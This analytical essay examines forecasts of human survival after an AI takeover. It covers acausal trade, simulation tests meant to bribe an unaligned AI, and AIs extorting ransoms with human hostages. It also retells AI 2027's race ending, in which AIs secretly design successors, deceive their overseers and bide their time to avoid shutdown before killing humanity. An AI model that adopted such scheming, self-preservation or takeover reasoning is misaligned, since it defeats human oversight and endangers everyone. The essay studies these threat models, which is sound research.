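Payment might not keep people alive if the AI could earn the same amount using fewer resources. If the buyer would pay just as much for brain scans, for example, the AI might scan everyone and let them die. The payment protects living people only if the buyer would pay enough extra for them. Matolcsi would give ten planets to an AI that left people alone on Earth, but only two to one that killed their bodies and ran them as uploads.

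The payer could be an alien civilisation that the AI meets, a civilisation it can never contact, or whoever runs a simulation that the AI might be living in. Each possibility makes different demands:

| | Aliens the AI later meets | Acausal trade | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must care about humans | Aliens within reach | Distant civilisations, or people in other branches of history | Whoever runs the simulation |
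| How the AI can rely on the deal | It can negotiate, but only long after deciding whether to save people | Both sides must predict each other's choices | It must guess what the simulators would reward |
| Which AIs would respond | Almost any that want resources | Those that consider what their choice implies about choices elsewhere | Those that take seriously the chance of being in a simulation |
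| What the payment must cover | The cost of keeping people or copies, given the chance of a sale | The cost of sparing people, given how rare payers are | The cost of sparing people if the world is real |

### Selling people to aliens

Trade with aliens is the simplest of these because it works like ordinary trade, but the buyers may be very far away. Matolcsi argues that the nearest expansionist aliens are probably at least 100 million light years from Earth, because if they were more common, some would already have conquered Earth. If humanity's AI and a civilisation at that distance set out towards each other at the same time, at almost the speed of light, they would meet in about 50 million years. An AI could keep a human population going for that long, but storing brain scans would be much easier, so this kind of trade is a better reason to expect stored copies than living people.

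Soares thinks a sale to aliens is more likely than rescue by distant civilisations. In a reply to Greenblatt, however, he wouldn't call most versions of it survival, because they involve a step that people would ordinarily call death. The AI might sell several copies of the same person. The copies might not be run until billions of years later, in an alien zoo, or the aliens might distort people's minds before restoring them. He accepts that the usual concept of death becomes unclear here, but considers the possibility too exotic, and too much like death, to mention every time he warns people about AI.

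This choice of definition can change a forecast a lot. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 takeovers, the AI scans everyone, lets their bodies die and eventually sells the copies to aliens who run them in decent conditions. If survival requires a living body, these cases add 20 percentage points to both the chance of extinction and expected fatalities. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* doesn't count an upload as a death if the person would be fine with it on reflection. If half of people would be fine with it, the same cases add ten points to expected fatalities and nothing to the chance of extinction. If every restored copy counts as the original person, they add nothing to either. But a forecasting question about whether there are living humans in 2100 would resolve as extinction in all 20 cases.

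### Soares's argument about decision theory

In acausal trade, the AI and a distant civilisation would cooperate without ever exchanging a message. The AI would spare people because it predicts that the civilisation will reward it, and the civilisation would reward it because it predicts that the AI will spare people. For example, if the AI wanted only paperclips, the civilisation could fill a few of its own planets with them.

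An AI that considers only what its actions cause would have no reason to take part, since nothing it does on Earth can make paperclips appear in an unreachable galaxy. To have a reason, an AI would also have to consider what its choice implies about the choices of agents who can predict it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that even if this way of deciding is best by its own standard, agents that use it won't necessarily gain more resources than others. An AI capable of taking over therefore might not reason this way.

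Soares argues that even an AI that reasoned this way wouldn't be generous. In the essay that Matolcsi was answering, he imagines people offering to release an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, in return for half the universe. The AI gains by keeping its promise only if people would have refused to release an AI that was going to break it. But they can't read its mind well enough to know which kind they have. If they release it because they think there is a 50% chance that it will keep its promise, they would also release one that was going to break it, and that AI would get twice as many paperclips. People who could read an AI's intentions well enough to enforce the deal could probably build a friendly AI instead. Soares also thinks the AI is much more likely to simply outwit them.

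This is a convincing argument against people bargaining with an AI just before it takes over. It is weaker against payment by mature civilisations with their own superintelligences, which might be able to predict what a newly powerful AI would do. Greenblatt complained that the essay seems to argue against an AI giving people even a tiny share, when it mostly refutes proposals for a large one. The payment could be tiny if Christiano is right about how little an AI would gain by killing everyone.

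### An insurance pool between civilisations

Greenblatt's example has three planets, each with an independent 50% chance of an AI takeover. Everyone agrees in advance that any planet that avoids takeover will use up to a thousandth of its resources to pay the AIs on the other planets to keep the humans there alive. People then die only if AIs take over all three planets, which has a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%. Without the agreement, the people on each planet would have a 50% chance of dying.

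Soares objects that failures are probably correlated. If alignment is equally hard everywhere, all three planets might succeed or fail together, in which case the agreement would save nobody. He also compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with an enormous tumour who wants to join an insurance pool. Healthier people might give him charity, but they wouldn't insure him. Greenblatt replies that the smoker could have joined at age ten, and that civilisations would honour the same kind of early agreement if they decided as though they didn't yet know how competent they were. Soares suspects that competent civilisations would find better ways to insure themselves.

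People might also get help from other branches of their own history. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches. People in some branches may solve alignment, and they would have a personal reason to pay, since the people in danger would include other versions of themselves and their families.

Soares warns that a 20% chance of success doesn't mean people succeed in 20% of branches. An engineer who gives a bridge a 20% chance of holding is mostly unsure how strong it is, and the bridge might hold in nearly every branch or in almost none. If people needed 75 lucky coin flips to avoid disaster, they would succeed in only about one branch in 40 sextillion (4 followed by 22 zeros). Soares calculates that the survivors in those branches would struggle to buy the people in the other branches a single star, even if they paid with everything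 they had.

Greenblatt thinks such extreme odds are hard to reconcile with working on AI safety. Suppose Soares's existence lowers the chance of a takeover by one in ten billion. Quantum randomness affected whether he was born, so a little of it a few decades ago can change the odds by at least that much. Soares agreed that small changes matter far more when they happen earlier. But branches that split off decades ago contain different people, who would also have many more doomed worlds to help.

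Soares accepts a simple condition for the AI to find an offer worthwhile:

share of worlds that survive × share of resources they pay > cost of sparing people

The following table uses a cost of one billionth of the AI's resources.

| Share of worlds that survive | Share of resources they pay | Payment compared with cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | One millionth | 100 times the cost |
| 1 in 100 | One millionth | 10 times the cost |
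| 1 in 1 billion | Everything | Equal |
| 1 in 10 billion | Everything | One tenth of the cost |
| 1 in 40 sextillion | Everything | Less than a trillionth of the cost |

The second row matches Greenblatt's deliberately cautious guess about evolved life in general, including aliens. Soares is willing to assume the 1%, but doubts that survivors would spend a millionth of their wealth on strangers. Greenblatt's argument about Soares's career shows that 75 coin flips is too pessimistic, but the fourth row shows that this isn't enough to make rescue likely. Greenblatt concedes that one surviving branch in ten billion would make trade difficult.

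Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they had this debate, thinks the amount of help from acausal trade depends on how often civilisations succeed at alignment. Someone who expects nearly all of them to fail should therefore expect little help, while someone who thinks humanity was unusually careless can be more hopeful.

### Could the AI be in a test?

Matolcsi proposes that if humanity succeeds, its descendants should simulate many civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. An AI that takes over in a simulation passes if it commits to leaving people free on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to commit before it becomes clever enough to investigate whether its world is real. An AI that passes receives ten real planets, while one that fails gets at most a server to run on. An AI in the real world couldn't tell that it wasn't in a simulation, so it might behave well too.

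Let p be the AI's probability that it is being tested. Sparing people costs it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if it is in a test, so it should spare them if

10p > 1 − p

or if p is above 1/11, about 9%. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the simulators will really pay, the threshold rises to 1/6, about 17%.

An AI that spares people gives up much more than one planet, because sparing them also delays its expansion. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay puts three galaxies out of reach, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If aliens are competing for the same space, Matolcsi thinks the loss could be as much as one part in 100 million. He would raise the AI's reward to match the loss.

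The simulations might persuade an AI that considers only the effects it causes, because inside a test its good behaviour would cause the reward. Soares argues that the number of simulations is irrelevant to an AI that cares about its total resources across all worlds. One test with a reward of ten million planets is worth as much to it as a million tests with a reward of ten planets each.

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the AI safety researcher Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an AI that had already won could also run simulations, so many that a young AI would expect to be in one of them, free to pursue its own goals. But adding simulations without rewards shouldn't change the young AI's choice, since it loses nothing of value by sparing the simulated people in them. To change that choice, the older AI would have to reward young AIs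 for killing people, and Matolcsi doubts that it would offer more than humans who especially want to save Earth.

Another objection was that an AI open to this sort of argument would also fall for scams, and so would never manage to take over. Greenblatt answered that the AI gains from this deal, so accepting it isn't a sign of gullibility. Still, an AI could be shrewd enough to take over and yet dismiss all talk of simulators, as many successful politicians would. Matolcsi considers this one of the more serious ways his plan could fail.

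It is also doubtful that humanity's descendants would pay. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, compared promising this now to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult would probably ignore. People who had survived might also prefer a rescue that takes fewer resources. Soares suggested that they could simulate the dead in their own part of the universe instead of paying an AI to spare them. That would not save the people on Earth or change a forecast of how many of them die.

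Soares also argued that simulators would waste nearly all their effort on AIs that never existed. He withdrew this objection while negotiating a bet with Matolcsi, because a mature civilisation could wait for real aliens nearby to start building a dangerous AI and then simulate that situation. But he still thinks the plan amounts to selling people to aliens, who could reveal themselves and buy them openly. He expects the result to be strange rather than nice, since many buyers would follow their own whims instead of honouring an agreement.

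Even a reliable offer might not prevent killing during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the reward for each death, but an AI would accept losing a few planets to improve its chance of gaining control of the universe. Greenblatt adds that the AI gives up the most by sparing people during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be able to predict what distant civilisations would do. Such offers are therefore mainly a reason to expect fewer deaths from industrial expansion, and they lower the chance of extinction more than they lower expected fatalities.

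### People as hostages

If outsiders would pay to keep people alive, an AI could also threaten to torture people unless the outsiders paid. Greenblatt notes that somebody else could pay the AI to carry out such a threat.

Suppose the ransom is 100 units and carrying out the threat costs the AI one unit. If a fraction q of its targets give in, threatening is profitable when

100q > 1 − q

or when q is above about 1%. The AI could profit from a policy under which 95% of its targets refuse and their hostages suffer.

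Soares thinks sensible agents refuse threats, because giving in encourages more of them. An AI that was certain of a refusal would have no reason to threaten. But it may not be certain, and *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that even very capable agents can end up in conflict, because the best strategy given what an agent knows can still turn out badly. For example, one side might sensibly adopt a policy of never giving in, and the other of always carrying out its threats.

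It can be hard to distinguish a fair payment from a ransom. If an AI gives up a year of expansion to protect people, a payment can compensate it for the loss. But if the AI would have ignored people had nobody valued them, and hurts them to get paid, it is extorting whoever values them. Matolcsi tries to avoid making threats himself by ensuring that every AI in his tests is better off than if he hadn't created it. A distant payer would find it harder to check whether an AI was exaggerating its losses.

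Shlegeris called acausal trade "potentially really scary" and advised Matolcsi not to commit to the plan in advance. Matolcsi then weakened his promise, saying he would support the plan if no serious new objection emerged.

Threats could matter a lot even if they are rare. Suppose there are 100 takeovers by AIs that don't care about people, and everyone would die in all of them without outside payment. Outsiders are willing to pay in 50 cases. This leads the AI to spare people in 40 of those cases, but in another it leads the AI to torture them, which is worse than death. Someone who thinks the step from death to torture is more than 40 times as bad as the step from death to survival is good would prefer that nobody had offered to pay.

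## Two written accounts of life after takeover: AI 2027 and permanent disempowerment

Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction is compatible with very different outcomes. People might die in the first week of a takeover or after years of comfort, and in the other 75% of cases the survivors might run their own towns or live in cages. Anyone who writes a scenario has to decide which of these happens and why.

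*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is the best-known scenario and has two endings. In the "race" ending, AIs take over and kill everyone. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people would probably live on in comfort but never regain control.

### What a story adds to a number

A scenario puts events in order, gives the AIs motives and describes the people who are left. This makes hidden assumptions easier to spot, but each added detail also makes the whole story less probable. For example, "American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal, take over, and everyone dies" can't be more likely than "AIs take over and everyone dies", because the second includes every future described by the first. The detailed version may still sound more likely, because the deal helps explain the takeover. Psychologists call the mistake of judging it more likely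 the conjunction fallacy. If a story has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has a 17% chance.

It follows that a critic who finds one implausible step hasn't shown much about the ending, since AIs could get there by another route.

The way the team wrote *AI 2027* matters too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that they wrote one period at a time and always chose the most plausible continuation. Their first draft produced the race ending. This is a sensible way to write a coherent story, but the result need not be the likeliest future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-run industry has a 55% chance of expanding quickly after a takeover and a 45% chance of expanding slowly:

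| Speed of expansion | Everyone dies | People survive |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (55%) | 33% | 22% |
| Slow (45%) | 4.5% | 40.5% |

People survive in 62.5% of these futures, and the most likely single story is slow expansion with survivors. A writer who picks the likelier option at each step would instead write a story in which everyone dies. That writer would first choose fast expansion over slow, and fast expansion in which everyone dies (33%) is more likely than fast expansion with survivors (22%).

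### The race ending

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In 2027 its AI, Agent-4, develops a jumble of goals that nobody intended, which roughly amount to doing impressive research, gaining knowledge and resources, and preserving its own power. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain, which is racing a Chinese rival, deploys Agent-5 after some debate.

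By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup, but it holds back because people could probably still switch it off. In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed. If it started colonising space a few years later, it would lose only a tiny part of the reachable universe, but a failed coup could stop it permanently because people still have nuclear weapons and more physical strength.

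So Agent-5 makes itself useful by advising politicians and managing the economy. It also persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America. By the end of 2028, the new AI-run industrial zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with Consensus-1. They believe it will serve everyone, but the old AIs have designed it together as a compromise between their own goals.

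By late 2029 the AIs have enough hard power to defeat humans by force, and everybody knows it. Consensus-1 still waits, because more power would make success more certain. Meanwhile most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people receive a luxurious basic income. Political leaders and managers go through the motions of their jobs, and people trust the AI more with every week that passes without treachery.

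In AI 2027, the robot economy runs out of room in early 2030 and starts to expand into the places where people live. After about three months, Consensus-1 decides that people are too much of an obstacle. It kills most of humanity within hours in a coordinated attack and then hunts down the survivors.

Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or revival. By 2035, only these scans and the genomes of humans, animals and plants remain of the old world. The AI has also engineered human-like creatures, which differ from humans roughly as corgis differ from wolves. They sit in something like offices, read about the AI's work and excitedly approve of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

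*AI 2027* places the takeover in 2030, but by the definition used here, in which AIs hold effectively all power, it has happened by late 2029. People then live in luxury for about half a year, so a forecast that they would be doing very well three months after the takeover would be correct.

Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a note that, because of the brain scans, "arguably" only a few people died. Under Greenblatt's definition, people would still count as dead if the AI never ran their copies.

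### Does the killing follow from the rest?

The decision to kill everyone is harder to justify than the decision to wait. Greenblatt thinks moving people into shelters would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and Consensus-1 has already waited years for its own security, so it could accept that delay to spare people. But if it doesn't care about them at all, it has no reason to, because the extra month, unlike the earlier wait, would gain it nothing it wants.

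So this step depends on the AI being completely indifferent to living people, and Kokotajlo and Lifland aren't confident that it would be. In another note, they say Agent-4 could quite plausibly care somewhat about people's well-being, rights and preferences. If some of that concern had passed to Consensus-1, the same story could have ended with people in shelters, or with industry moving into space and leaving part of the Earth alone. They also mention that the AI could preserve the Earth and get materials from Mercury and the asteroids instead.

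### How confident are the scenario's writers?

The introduction to *AI 2027* calls the scenario a "best guess" but also one of many possible futures, and compares forecasting it to predicting how a third world war would go. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe it as something like their mode, or single most likely case, though they mainly mean the date AGI arrives. A mode can have a low probability if there are many alternatives.

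The AI 2027 team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got feedback from more than 100 people. In 2021, Kokotajlo had written a scenario that correctly anticipated chip export controls and AIs that reason step by step. This record is a good reason to take his technical forecasts seriously, but it doesn't test his predictions about how AIs would behave once they are in charge. The team considers its forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and the killing in the scenario takes place in 2030.

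According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a later update moved superintelligence to 2034 and gave no date for the destruction of humanity. The delay makes little difference to how AIs would treat people, because in the story people die once the AI no longer needs them and wants their land.

By July 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his forecast earlier again, to a median of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that he thought AIs were more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. That is closer to a forecast of takeover, or attempted takeover, than of what would follow it. His team's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, proposes a slower path based on a deal between the United States and China. He gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it,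 but that figure doesn't separate extinction from other catastrophes.

### The case for survival without control

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* starts from the idea that powerful groups mistreat weaker ones, such as farm animals and conquered peoples, mostly while getting something useful from them. A technologically mature superintelligence could do everything better without humans, so it would have no reason to put them to work, farm them or keep them poor.

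An AI with an overwhelming advantage would also have little reason to let humans die. Species mostly go extinct when preserving them is difficult or takes a lot of resources, but such an AI could protect people using few resources and wouldn't have to fear them.

In this argument, once the AI had set aside some resources for humanity, it would have no reason to manage them badly. People could have as good a life as those resources allowed, including real choices of their own. They would be permanently short only of matter and computing power, because they would get a tiny sliver of the about four billion galaxies within reach. This shortage would prevent them from ever growing into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge, and in the very distant future it would limit how long they could live.

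The argument needs several things to be true:

- AIs care about humanity at least slightly, perhaps because they learned from human writing. The essay compares this to people not wanting an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if saving it were safe and trivially cheap.
- People get through the transition, when AIs are powerful but don't yet have an overwhelming advantage and might still gain from killing them.
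- The AIs can coordinate well enough to stop their own values from drifting, so that the slight concern lasts.

The first condition restates the disputed claim that AIs would care slightly about humans, so the essay gives no independent reason to expect survival. Its distinctive prediction is that if AIs do keep people alive, those people will have a good quality of life.

The forecast also covers more than an AI takeover. The essay predicts disempowerment if companies stay on their present course and soon build AGI, whether AIs seize power or people gradually hand it over. In one scenario it describes, early AGIs delay superintelligence for decades because they don't know how to align it with their own interests. One commenter found this very unlikely and expected AGIs to push ahead instead. But the forecast doesn't depend on this delay, since the essay also allows for superintelligence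 arriving quickly.

### What counts as humanity surviving?

A commenter objected that a superintelligence might find it most efficient to turn the biosphere into computing hardware, and that if it was at all impatient, it might do so before it had finished scanning everyone. A defender of the argument conceded that an especially stingy AI could even skip the scans and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. This would kill everyone alive today but preserve "the future of humanity", which the essay defines as whatever develops from present civilisation, with or without biological humans.

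By that definition, the race ending might also become permanent disempowerment, because Consensus-1 stores everyone's brain scan and might one day revive people in a comfortable simulated world. In the essay's terms, that could count as humanity surviving, but a forecaster counting living bodies in 2031 would record extinction. The "baseline" in the essay's title therefore shouldn't reassure people who want to go on living.

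Another commenter returned to Yudkowsky's comparison between sparing sunlight for the Earth and a billionaire giving away a few dollars, and added an example of real generosity. Jeff Bezos recovered Apollo 11's engines from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. Other people may value the gift, but they didn't choose it. An AI might likewise be generous to humanity by giving it storage space for brain scans. This seems a better objection than the original comparison, because even an AI willing to spend something on people would need a reason to spend it on what they want.

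A third critic called the expected outcome very fragile, because an AI that valued people a little less would let them die, and one that valued them a little more would share power. The first claim is right if the AI values people barely enough to keep them alive. It is doubtful that valuing them a little more would lead it to share power, because it could give people a thousand times what they need to survive and still keep every important decision for itself. By Greenblatt's estimate, that would take only a millionth of its resources.

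### Competition among AIs

Competition is a more serious problem for the argument. AIs would build other AIs, which would differ in how much they cared about people and how good they were at acquiring resources. Those better at acquiring resources, and at making successors like themselves, would multiply. Caring about people wouldn't help them do this, so after many generations AIs might no longer care about people, even if the first ones did.

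An AI that paused to protect people would fall further behind its rivals the faster they were all growing. Suppose two AIs have equally large economies that double every year, and one stops growing for a month to protect people. It ends up about 6% smaller than its rival and stays that far behind if both then grow at the same rate. If their economies double every month, the pause leaves it half as large as its rival. *AI 2027* gives a doubling time of about a year or less for the robot economy, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that doubling in a few weeks should eventually be possible.

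Upkeep is different because, once people are safe, spending a billionth of its income on them would hardly slow an AI down. The danger then is that AIs fail to pass on their concern for people when they design their successors, since rivals don't punish an AI for dropping it.

AIs could escape this process by agreeing to compete less destructively, or one AI could get so far ahead that it had no competitors. A patient AI could also copy its rivals' ruthlessness and postpone any kindness until it was secure, though by then humans might survive only as scans or genomes. Superintelligences would probably learn to coordinate eventually, because an all-out race wastes resources that all of them want. It is less clear whether they would learn before competition had removed any concern for people.

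In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal while people are still alive, and their joint successor has no rival. Everyone still dies, because the AIs made the deal to serve their own goals at humanity's expense. Coordination between AIs can preserve concern for people only if the AIs have that concern to begin with.

Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is pessimistic even about AIs that obey their users. He expects people to voluntarily hand over more and more power until AIs control the future and an ever-growing share of its real resources, and he thinks humans are unlikely to survive that for long. His argument directly challenges the idea that humans could permanently lose control and still live comfortably, although his scenario isn't a takeover as defined here, because no AI has to defy its developers.

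### The two accounts on five measures

The race ending needs two columns, because people's lives change so much in 2030.

| Measure | *AI 2027* in late 2029 | *AI 2027* after the killing | Permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | People are alive and have cures for most diseases | Everyone is dead, with brain scans in storage | Humanity continues, perhaps as uploads or later reconstructions |
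| Bodily freedom | Mostly intact, but only while the AI allows it | None | Probably wide, within the space and resources allowed |
| Material comfort | Luxury for most people | None | As good as a small allowance can provide |
| Political power | Leaders keep their titles but not their power | None | Perhaps over local affairs, but not over the AIs |
| Share of the future's resources | Nothing secure | None | A tiny sliver |

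In the race ending of AI 2027, people in late 2029 live much as the essay predicts they would live permanently. They are comfortable and mostly free but powerless, and they couldn't tell from their daily lives which of the two futures they were in. An AI that intends to keep people alive would treat them well, but so would one that was waiting until it could kill them safely. Once the AI has nothing left to gain by waiting and people are in its way, good treatment becomes much better evidence that it intends to keep them alive. In the race ending, that period lasts about three months.

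The essay's argument is strongest on material comfort, because an AI that keeps people alive could make them rich with few extra resources. The argument is weaker on bodily freedom, because an AI might upload everyone without asking, or stop them from having children, and still believe it was looking after humanity.

### Where outcomes worse than death would fall

In an outcome worse than death, people would be alive but suffering, with no bodily freedom. Neither account describes this. Consensus-1 kills people quickly, and the essay predicts no exploitation because humans would have no practical use.

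That reasoning covers mistreatment as a by-product of work or farming, but not an AI that wants something from people for its own sake. In a mild example from *AI 2027*, the AI makes human-like creatures that approve of everything. They aren't useful to the robot economy, but the AI likes their approval. These creatures seem happy enough, but an AI whose odd preferences required distress would have just as much reason to cause it. The AI in *AI 2027* also keeps the brain scans partly for study, and running a human mind in an experiment could be very unpleasant for that mind. Using captives to make threats could also lead to mistreatment.

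The Forecasting Research Institute's thousand-year question and Manifold's market on what experts will believe in 2100 both put these outcomes in the same category as extinction, and Greenblatt gives no number for them.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* implies a loose limit on how many people could go on living in conditions worse than death. If about half of the people now alive would die on average, then on average no more than about half could survive in such conditions. This limit doesn't count suffering before death or the suffering of copies. An AI could run the same brain scan thousands of times, so more minds could suffer than there were people alive when the takeover began.
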